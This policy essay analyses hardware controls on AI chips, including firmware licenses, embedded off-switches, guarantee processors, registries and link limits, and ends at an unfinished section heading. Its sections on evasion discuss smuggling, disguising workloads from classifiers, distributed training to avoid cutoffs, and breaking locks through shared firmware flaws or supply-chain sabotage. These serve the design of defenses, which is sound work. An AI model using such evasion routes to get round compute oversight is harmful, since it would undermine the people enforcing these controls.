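In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the network interface controller, which connects AI chips to the rest of the data center, as a promising place for the guarantee processor. Recent controllers can already run programs and encrypt up to 800 gigabits of data a second, and a different manufacturer can supply a replacement, as Amazon does for some of its Nvidia systems. The controller handles traffic between servers, so a controller that blocked data would keep a chip out of a large training run. Chips inside the same server could still work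 together over their own connections.

Ansari thinks one enclosed processor would be easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it would also be a single point of failure. Nobody has published a figure for how much the AI chip would slow down if it had to send all its data past a second processor. Petrie and Aarne hope to keep the overhead to 1 or 2 percent in typical conditions. They guess that developers might accept 5 percent if they needed the system to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent if it had high-level political support.

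The guarantee processor could also limit the authorizer. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical paper about controlling deployed AI agents, combines the guarantee processor with an expiring license that gives a device a budget. The processor enforces a maximum that no license can exceed, so an authorizer could cut an owner's budget to zero but could not approve unlimited use, whether by mistake or under pressure.

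### What exists and which chips it could cover

| Design | What has to change | What happens without a license | Could it cover chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware license | Firmware | The chip halts | Yes, if it has the security features and the owner installs the update |
| RAND's offline licensing | Firmware, and probably circuits that enforce the limits | The chip runs at 1 percent of its performance | Perhaps in a weaker form that relies on existing counters |
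| Petrie's embedded off-switch | Thousands of circuits on the chip | The chip's results become useless | No |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | The processor blocks certain jobs, or all of them | Perhaps, with added or replaced parts |

The firmware license is the closest to practical use. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six months, and that chips could have it within a year. Petrie thought the license would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021, because the mining limit had to recognize what kind of work the GPU was doing. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU, and new firmware could run the license checks on one of them.

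Two years after Petrie's estimate, nobody had publicly demonstrated the lock. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and rated them 2 or 3 on a scale of technological readiness that runs to 9. Ansari gave the guarantee processor the same rating.

The lack of a prototype is stronger evidence that chipmakers are unwilling to build one than that a technical barrier exists. Outside researchers cannot load a license check onto an H100 because the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. This also prevents anyone outside Nvidia from testing Petrie's three-month estimate, which Petrie made without access to the chip's private design.

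A prototype exists for one part of the guarantee processor. According to Petrie and Aarne, it measures an AI chip's power use in detail from outside, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing, but it cannot stop the chip. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on software that uses chips' secret keys to produce a trustworthy record of how a developer trained a model. This software would not lock the chip either, because the developer can choose to run other software.

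Designs that need new hardware would take longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee processors ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centers planned for the late 2020s. They roughly estimate that adding such hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years from when chipmakers start work. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the new designs would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030, and older chips would remain useful for years afterward. The embedded off-switch faces a similar delay because it also has to be part of the chip's layout before manufacture.

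For chips already sold, the firmware license works only if the owner installs the update that adds it. A chip that never receives the update keeps running its old firmware without a license, because rollback protection takes effect only after an update. An owner who installs the update can prove it by attestation, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that some data-center chips still in use are too old to support attestation, and predicts that a substantial share of the world's computing power will remain outside any hardware controls during a long transition.

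Chips that the manufacturer has not yet shipped are the easiest to include. CNAS suggested putting early versions of the operating license on chips bound for countries where the risk of smuggling is high, and tying them to the terms of the export license. The manufacturer could install the firmware and raise the version counter at the factory, so the buyer would never have a version without the lock.

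Petrie and Aarne also consider adding hardware to existing chips. A data center could replace its network controllers, or plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot that gives it access to the AI chip's memory. They think this might matter most in countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips and would otherwise have no way to join an agreement. An added part is easier to disconnect than a built-in one, so it would need a sealed enclosure, and technicians would have to fit one to every chip or server.

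## Whether disabling chips would limit a training run

A lock that reliably stops one chip does not necessarily stop a training run, which may use tens of thousands of them. For a registry and operating licenses to limit a run, five premises have to hold:

1. Frontier training needs many advanced chips.
2. The registry and the licenses cover nearly all of those chips.
3. The authorizer, which issues the licenses, can tell which chips are serving a prohibited run.
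4. The authorizer can withhold licenses in time.
5. The developer cannot continue by other means.

Suppose for now that no owner can break the lock itself.

### How many chips a run needs

The largest training runs most clearly need many chips. Grok 4's used the equivalent of an estimated 145,000 H100s for 100 days. But the number of chips needed to reach a compute limit falls in proportion to the limit, and some proposed limits are far below the frontier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

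A run of that size no longer takes many chips. In August 2026 the Marin project began training an open model with 535 billion parameters. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) expected the training to take about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned total as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 Nvidia racks of 72 GPUs each. So 792 recent chips are enough for a run almost three times the treaty's limit.

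A developer who trains for longer needs fewer chips. Long runs are wasteful today because a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish first. Using a formula from Epoch AI, Rahman estimates that the longest practical run at current rates of progress is about four and a half months, half of Epoch AI's own figure. A treaty that slowed progress in chips, methods and spending across the field would let a patient evader use fewer chips, because the maximum would rise to about two years. In that time, about 3,900 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP, compared with 29,000 in 100 days.

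### Which chips the licenses would cover

CNAS estimates that developing secure enough hardware would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds four years for such chips to become widespread. If work started in December 2026, licenses would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034. Firmware licenses could reach new chips much sooner, but they would not reach old chips whose owners refuse the update.

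Hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari points out that new chipmakers may emerge while the controls are being deployed. A scheme that takes eight years to deploy could therefore arrive after production has spread to more companies.

The percentage of chips covered by licenses can also be misleading, because an evader needs only enough unlicensed chips for one run. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the world's stock of Nvidia, Google and Amazon AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. If licenses covered 95 percent of that, the remaining 785,000 could still do 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Those chips would probably belong to many owners, which is the main reason to think most of those runs would never happen.

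Some single owners already have enough chips for a smaller training run. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, by mid-2022. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could do about 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly three times what DeepSeek later used to train its V3 model.

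Owners also have good reason to keep old chips running. CNAS (2026) reports that an H100 costs more to rent now than it did several years ago, because demand has grown faster than supply.

Old chips will fall behind the frontier, since training runs that grow fivefold each year are 625 times larger after four years. But as long as those chips work, they can still reach a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP.

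Smuggling adds to the stock of chips that the controls don't cover. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* judged that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine US limits significantly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in eight months. At the H100's release price, that amount would buy about 4,700 chips, enough for a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

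China's own chips are a harder gap to close because they would need licenses only if China required them. Huawei chips made up about 6 percent of world capacity in 2025, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, or enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Ansari found that experts disagree about how fast this share could grow. One assessment puts Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key areas, while another describes Chinese chips as close to recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the development of a rival's chip industry. A mandatory license could have a similar effect if foreign buyers did not trust the authorizer.

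A scheme with large gaps could still bind most current frontier developers. According to data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15 percent. A US law could therefore cover most of the largest clusters, whose owners are well-known companies that can't easily hide. No such law is pending, and the Chip Security Act would not apply to chips in the United States.

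### Telling which chips serve the run

Because the license meter in Petrie's firmware design counts only clock cycles, it shows how long a chip worked but not what it computed.

Rationing the licenses doesn't solve this. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s can do 10^26 FLOP of work for its customers every 29 days, so any allowance large enough for that business is also large enough for a frontier training run.

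The authorizer would need information from outside the license system. Developers could declare large runs in advance, and owners could declare what each cluster is for. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how they were connected. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out chips that owners run for themselves.

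Software can also guess the type of work from a cluster's power use, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong if violations are rare. If a rule forbade all training at certain sites and 100 of 10,000 jobs broke it, a classifier that was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 permitted ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The accuracy figure also comes from settings where owners cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested classifiers against owners who disguise their work.

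Inspectors could get better evidence from a network tap, a device that records everything going into and out of a cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, describe how this would work for a cluster that is supposed to be answering customers' requests. The tap logs the requests and answers, and a second cluster repeats some of the work to check that the answers match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would put the check at the data center's link to the outside world, so one device could cover the whole site. If the logged work accounted for only half of what the chips could have done, inspectors would have a reason to ask about the remaining capacity.

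An operating license could give owners a reason to accept these checks. CNAS suggested using licenses against anyone who refuses a legally required verification. Owners who wanted a renewal would then have to show what their chips were doing, so the authorizer would not have to prove it.

If the authorizer knows which company is breaking the rule but not which chips it is using, it could cut off all of the company's chips. That would stop the run and every service the company provides from those chips.

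### How much work remains after a cutoff

Take an owner with 100,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which together make 4 × 10^19. Suppose the authorizer decides to stop renewals just after every chip has loaded a new license. The chips can still do the following work:

- With 30-day licenses: 4 × 10^19 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP
- With one-day licenses: 4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

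With 30-day licenses, the owner could start a run of 10^26 FLOP on the day of the cutoff and finish it legally. One-day licenses would leave only about a thirtieth of that. Stored licenses make the delay longer:

| Length of each license | Work left with no spare licenses | Work left with two spare licenses per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
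| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The middle column gives the worst case. If the cutoff came at a random point in the license period, the owner could on average get half as much further work from the chips. The same would be true if the chips' licenses expired on different days, and the run would also lose some chips every day.

Larger clusters need shorter licenses. Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could do 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP on a one-day license. To keep that total below 10^25 FLOP, the authorizer would have to issue licenses lasting less than five hours. It could reserve such short licenses for the few largest sites, which have staff and good network connections, and let small owners renew monthly.

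The authorizer also has to discover the run before it can act. The cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10^26 FLOP 29 days after it starts. If investigators need two weeks to notice the run and officials take another week to decide, the run can still finish if the chips' licenses have more than eight days left by then. Advance declarations of training runs would help more than faster decisions, because the authorizer could refuse the licenses before the run began.

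Developers save copies of a model throughout training in case hardware fails. If a kill switch disables their chips when a run is 80 percent complete, they still have a partly trained model. It may be good enough to use, and they can resume training on any other chips they can find.

### Training over ordinary networks

Those other chips may not have to be in one place. In conventional training, the copies of a model exchange updates after every batch of data, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, has each site train its own copy for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality, and newer methods also compress the updates.

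*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralized training, in which many independent participants contribute chips. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down, but with decentralized training the authorizer also has no one owner to cut off.

Decentralized training runs have so far been small. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest at the time, in which participants came and went while training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Rahman estimates that it used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. In July, *Agora* (2026) reported a 40-day run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. The run trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), at 63 percent of the efficiency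 of a conventional H100 cluster. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, it took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency stayed the same at any scale, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about half a million such machines.

Disabling chips probably would not limit a training run. With DiLoCo, a method for training across separate sites, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a developer using 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as in a single cluster. Researchers are still reducing these losses. *SPICE* (November 2026) found that when communication is tightly limited, sending less data to more partners works better than sending more data to fewer.

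Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers that unlikely this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips, though it thinks the technical problems are solvable.

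A rich developer that secretly spread its own chips over many sites would be a more serious threat. Rahman's simulation suggests that such a developer could exceed the existing compute thresholds while keeping each site too small to fall under any proposed reporting rule, though training would cost more than in a single data center. The simulation extrapolates far beyond any published experiment, so its cost estimates for the largest runs are very uncertain. Companies may also link several huge data centers, as in the 10-gigawatt example in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, but data centers that large are easy to find.

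Spreading chips across many sites works better for evading rules about cluster size than for evading licenses, because a licensed chip needs a renewal wherever it is. Unlicensed chips are again the weakness, including the consumer GPUs that most registry proposals leave out. Rahman notes that newer methods can combine different kinds of chips in one run, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and exceed a limit without the authorizer's knowledge.

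Rahman, who defends compute limits, expects a registry with location checks to work well against private developers and moderately well against governments. Defenders also argue that a run spread over hundreds of sites needs more people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would reward people who report violations of chip export rules, and Rahman proposes a similar program for unauthorized training. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence there of the others. Kryś and colleagues add that export controls still matter because training over a network requires chips.

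### Doing more with less compute

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Rahman uses an estimate that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, becomes three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, and a 100-day run would need about 1,100 H100s instead of 29,000.

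Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts regularly lower the limit, which they could do whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. But each reduction would bring more ordinary users under the rule. Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work. Marin, which publishes its code, data and results as it goes, would already be over the draft treaty's limit.

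Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a small model trained on the outputs of a large one acquires much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" above the limit, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that is below the limit. Licenses could close that loophole by stopping the teacher's training, but they would do much less about distillation from large models that already exist. Distillation is therefore a strong objection to the idea that licenses could keep existing abilities from spreading, but a weaker one to the idea that they could delay the next, more capable generation.

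Developers also do more of the work after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts it to favor the better ones. Most of the computing time goes into generating attempts, which needs little communication between chips. In late 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized run of this kind. It used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the model.

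This shift complicates any rule about training, because generating attempts looks much like answering customers. A finished model can also give better answers by computing for longer on each one, without any training. A clock-cycle license has an advantage here because it stops all work when it expires. But the authorizer would still need a reason to cut the owner off, and a limit on training FLOP would not provide one.

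### Limiting the links between chips

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a different restriction in 2024, called Fixed Set. Each chip could exchange data at full speed with a small preapproved group, or pod, but only slowly with chips outside it. The pods could serve customers but could not efficiently combine for a large training run. Because the limit would always be active, nobody would have to detect a forbidden run and stop it in time.

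Fixed Set relies on training a model creating far more traffic between chips than using it to answer questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training a model of 671 billion parameters moves around 10^11 bytes a second between groups of chips. A rack of 72 GPUs answering questions with the same model needs only about 10^6 bytes a second, a hundred thousand times less.

A project supervised by MIRI tested whether traffic between machines could distinguish training from permitted uses, using two machines with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation, the heaviest permitted use, peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second separated ordinary training from the permitted uses. The project also tested DiLoCo, a training method that reduces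 communication between machines, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor detected.

The result is encouraging for pretraining, but the test used only four GPUs, far fewer than a frontier cluster has. The monitor was also software on the owner's machines, and the owner could easily alter it to report false numbers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or methods that adjust only a small part of a model, both of which send less data. They also expect that better distributed training could eventually stay under the limit.

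Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a version for whole data centers, with one 72-GPU rack per pod and a router that sends customers' requests to pods at random. It estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would cost at least 350 times as much as usual. That figure is weak evidence because an AI model produced the analysis behind it, nobody has built or attacked the system, and the company has a commercial interest in such products. The proposed cap is 125 times higher than the one in the four-GPU test, so the design depends heavily on a new model being too large to fit in one pod. The design is not meant to stop developers from training models of the current size or smaller.

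Even a perfect Fixed Set would allow some training inside each pod. At the speed planned for Marin, a single 72-GPU rack could do about 10^24 FLOP in a year. This would be a minor loophole under a limit of 10^26 FLOP but a serious one under the draft treaty.

Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative and those in the surrounding network equipment as near-term. Network limits could also cover chips already sold, an advantage over licenses that need new hardware. But they would not work on smuggled chips, because the owner would have to let someone install and guard the equipment. Fixed Set seems most useful for data centers whose owners have agreed to stop large training runs but want to keep serving customers.

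### Which runs the tools could stop, delay or miss

| Training run | Likely effect of a registry and licenses |
|---|---|
| A known company trains on 100,000 licensed chips with one-day licenses | They stop the run within a day of the cutoff |
| The same company has 30-day licenses | They could stop a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that is less than half finished, but not one of 10^26 |
| A company loses its licensed chips but has some unlicensed ones | They delay the run |
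| A developer uses only smuggled chips, or chips sold before the scheme began | They miss it, unless inspectors find the chips |
| A Chinese developer uses Huawei chips | They miss it, unless China joins |
| Volunteers train a model on consumer GPUs | They miss it, but such runs are still far below the frontier |
| A company improves an existing model by reinforcement learning | They stop it only if the authorizer cuts off all the company's chips |

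The length of a delay depends on how many unlicensed chips the developer can find. If a run has 50 days left when the licenses expire, and the developer can replace only a tenth of the chips, finishing the run will take at least 500 days. Investigators would have that long to find the replacements. But if training methods kept improving at the current rate, a competitor starting from nothing after those 500 days could train an equivalent model with less than a quarter of the original run's compute.

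## Whether the lock holds when the owner has the chip

Most computer security protects a device's owner from outsiders, and the owner helps by guarding the building and installing updates. A license lock has to withstand attacks by the owner. A smuggler who has the chip can study it for months, ruin as many chips as they can afford, and keep trying without alerting anyone.

Commercial chips rarely offer this kind of protection. Researchers showed in 2025 that they could get at encrypted data by physically tapping a server's memory connection. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its security feature does not cover physical attacks. That is reasonable for a product whose buyers guard their own servers, but a license lock could not exclude physical attacks. Ansari quotes a similar warning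 from RAND that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack."

### How secure is secure enough

No lock can resist every attacker forever, so a useful standard has to specify the attacker. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a paper about AI devices outside data centers, argues that a security claim should state how much time and equipment and how many captured devices the attacker has. Petrie and Aarne aim for a lock that would cost most owners more to break than they would gain. A lock that a good laboratory can open once might still meet that target, since a single unlocked H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

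Petrie is more specific about the embedded off-switch. Its goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and the main threat is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Those two numbers imply a price for the lock:

- 10,000 H100s × $34,000 = $340 million
- $1 billion − $340 million = $660 million left for breaking locks
- $660 million ÷ 10,000 = $66,000 per chip

The design meets its goal if defeating the lock costs more than about $66,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the research costs. A project that defeated the lock could use its chips to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

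A much weaker lock would deter an ordinary company as long as unlocked chips were for sale. Nobody would pay $50,000 to unlock a chip if an equivalent one without a lock cost $40,000. As the older, unlocked chips wore out or became outdated, breaking locks would become more worthwhile.

### Who might attack the lock

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, they spend little and badly want to avoid getting caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend a lot but still have to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, they spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. A state that has publicly left a treaty fits the openly adversarial setting. In practice, a smuggler with a hidden warehouse does too, because although he fears the police, he has no reason to worry about leaving marks on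 a chip that no inspector will see.

Ansari instead classifies adversaries by their abilities:

| Adversary | Likely attacks | Suitable defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, errors in the license check, disguised workloads | Signed firmware, checks at startup, keys built into the chip |
| Well-funded groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips, such as inducing errors or measuring power use | Circuits hardened against these attacks, or a sealed enclosure |
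| States | Laboratory work on single chips, and sabotage of the design or manufacture | Inspections, dissection of sample chips, comparison with the registry |

If a state wants to appear to be keeping a treaty, it can use even excellent laboratories to break the lock only as far as it can keep the work secret. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to trust only a few employees with such a scheme, because any of them could report it. They also point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars pass emissions tests. They think a state could involve hundreds of people in secret, or thousands if it no longer cared about secrecy.

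Company attacks, in the first row of the table, are the easiest problem. Ansari considers them manageable with techniques that already exist in some form on chips like the H100. Hardening against physical attacks is less certain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that much of the research concerns smartcards and other small, low-power chips, and that the equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper.

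### Do many locks favor the defender?

Petrie argues that the embedded off-switch reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need only one success, because they would have to defeat every one of thousands of security blocks without damaging the chip.

The arithmetic supports this if attacks on different blocks succeed or fail independently. Suppose an attacker can defeat any one block 99.9 percent of the time, and a single failed attack ruins the chip. The chance of defeating all 1,000 blocks on a chip is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 blocks, it is about 1 in 22,000.

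But Petrie later writes that an attacker would need to disable "the majority" of the blocks, which is a much weaker claim. If any 5,001 of the 10,000 were enough, and a failed attempt left a block locked without ruining the chip, the same attacker would almost always succeed. The correct version depends on whether the owner can arrange the work to avoid circuits that are still locked. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks. The advantage therefore comes from careful placement as much as from the number of blocks.

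The blocks also have to differ from one another, because an attacker who found an error in one license check could bypass every block with the same circuit. If a chip used four kinds of block, as Petrie's design allows, an attacker would need four separate flaws to unlock the whole chip.

The case for many blocks is stronger against physical alteration. The circuits on advanced chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve, and the designer can place each lock next to the circuit it controls, so that an editing slip would damage both. Unlocking 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 100 million alterations. If each took an hour, one machine would need more than 11,000 years.

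### One chip and ten thousand

Stealing a model may require breaking into only one device, but evading a license for frontier training means unlocking thousands. How hard it is to unlock each additional chip therefore matters more than how hard it is to unlock the first.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip with an AI model built into its wiring, estimates that physically reading out such a chip would cost at least $50,000. The equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. These prices are a rough guide to the cost of unlocking a chip, which could be higher because the chip has to work afterward, but could fall with practice.

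If each chip cost $50,000 to unlock, unlocking 10,000 would cost $500 million, which is within the budget of Petrie's imagined project. At $5,000 a day for laboratory time, $50,000 pays for ten days per chip, so 10,000 chips would take 100,000 days. Finishing in a year would require about 274 laboratories, each working on one chip at a time.

Ansari calls it economically implausible to alter or probe thousands of chips individually, even for highly capable actors. On these figures, that seems right for a company but too confident for a state, which could afford $500 million. For a state, the shortage of laboratories and skilled staff looks like a more serious obstacle than the cost. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious and allow that a state might develop a systematic process for disabling locks. How well that would work depends on how often an alteration succeeds and how many machines are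 available.

If every chip shares the same flaw, finding it once makes it possible to unlock all of them, so the cost per chip falls as the number of chips grows. Suppose researchers spend $50 million finding an error in the lock's firmware, and using it then takes $10 of a technician's time per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost about $5,000 each, and unlocking a million would cost $60 each. Software has already defeated the cryptomining limits on shipped Nvidia GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* and TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*.

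A secret shared by all the chips is just as dangerous. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure whose physical properties generate the key that decrypts the chip's firmware, so opening the enclosure destroys the key. But if all the chips run the same firmware, an attacker needs only one decrypted copy, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak. Giving each chip its own secrets avoids this, although anyone who stole the authorizer's signing keys could still license any chip.

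The manufacturer can fix a flaw in firmware with an update, and the authorizer can refuse licenses to chips that don't install it. These measures protect only chips whose locks still work, since an owner who has broken the lock no longer needs a license. A flaw in the circuits of the embedded off-switch would last as long as the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that replacing chips often limits the damage, because attackers have to start again with each new generation whose designers have fixed the old flaws.

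### Sabotage before the chip is sold

A state might do better to alter the chips' design or manufacturing process than to attack thousands of finished chips, because the factory would then copy the hidden weakness onto every chip it made. Ansari considers this the more serious state threat. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a monitor built into AI chips, concedes that a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that weaknesses introduced before manufacture can go unnoticed until the chips are in use.

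Chip designers routinely include circuits from other companies, which creates many opportunities for sabotage. An international agreement would create more. Petrie and Aarne point out that the states bound by a treaty may help design the lock, and one of them could push for an enclosure with a weakness that only its own laboratories know how to exploit.

The risk depends on whom the lock is meant to restrain. If the United States used licenses to enforce export controls on American-designed chips, a foreign government would have to infiltrate the supply chain to compromise the lock. If a treaty also restrained the United States, then the United States would have a motive to cheat too, and it has the best access to the leading chip designers. China would therefore have good reason to distrust the lock.

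Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If a saboteur altered 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 299 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If the saboteur altered all of them, any sample would include the change, but examiners would still have to recognize it among some 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden circuits harder to find, though it also makes finished chips harder to attack.

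In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya would treat any chip that a country did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection, because nobody has yet found a way to prove that an advanced chip is free of sabotage. The paper proposes simple monitoring devices from separate suppliers, with results that each side can compare. This is a good alternative for checking what a data center does, but it cannot replace the lock because the monitors don't stop the chips from working.

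### Tamper-proofing or tamper evidence

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* defines four terms for protection against physical interference:

- Tamper-proof hardware is beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant hardware is too expensive for some of them to defeat.
- Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered with it.
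- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to interference, for example by deleting its keys.

An enclosure could be tamper-proof against companies but only tamper-resistant against states. Petrie and Aarne found four commercial devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

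*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the current version of the standard was not designed to protect against states. It estimates that developing such protection would take 18 months to four years, the same range CNAS gave in 2024 for its security module.

AI chips are also hard to enclose securely. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without giving an intruder a way in. Enclosures make repairs harder too, because technicians who may not open one have to replace everything inside it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones.

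Sealing a whole rack with some spare chips would make repairs less urgent, but it would also help an attacker. With 72 chips to a rack, an attacker who wanted 10,000 chips would have to open 139 enclosures, instead of 10,000 if each chip were sealed separately.

Hardware that reveals tampering is easier to build than hardware that prevents it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-proof packaging for measuring devices as "much more technically challenging" than tamper-evident packaging. CNAS would start with tamper-evident chips and occasional inspections, then work toward tamper-proof chips. Ansari prefers tamper evidence for treaties and compares it to nuclear inspections, where a state can break the rules but risks leaving evidence.

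This approach relies on deterrence. Cankaya adopts a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If cheating would bring in $100 million and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the penalty has to exceed about $105 million. If the owner can pass off half of all discoveries as equipment faults, the penalty has to be twice as high. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate a suspicious result.

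The seals don't have to be perfect either. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do it on a large fraction of a data center's chips without being detected. If an owner had visibly tampered with a tenth of the chips, 29 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The owner might report the altered chips as lost, but thousands of losses would attract attention in a registry. An attacker can practice on copies of the equipment, which is a good reason to combine seals with cameras and guards.

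Tamper evidence only works if someone inspects the chips. It suits a known data center whose owner has agreed to visits, but officials can often cut off such an owner by other means. The license lock matters most for smuggled chips and for states that have abandoned an agreement, where it has to resist attack without inspections. Petrie and Aarne therefore want hardware that disables itself permanently before an attacker can remove the lock. Nobody knows whether that would push the cost past $66,000 a chip, because nobody has publicly built a license lock for an AI chip that others could try to break.

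## What could go wrong with a switch over many chips

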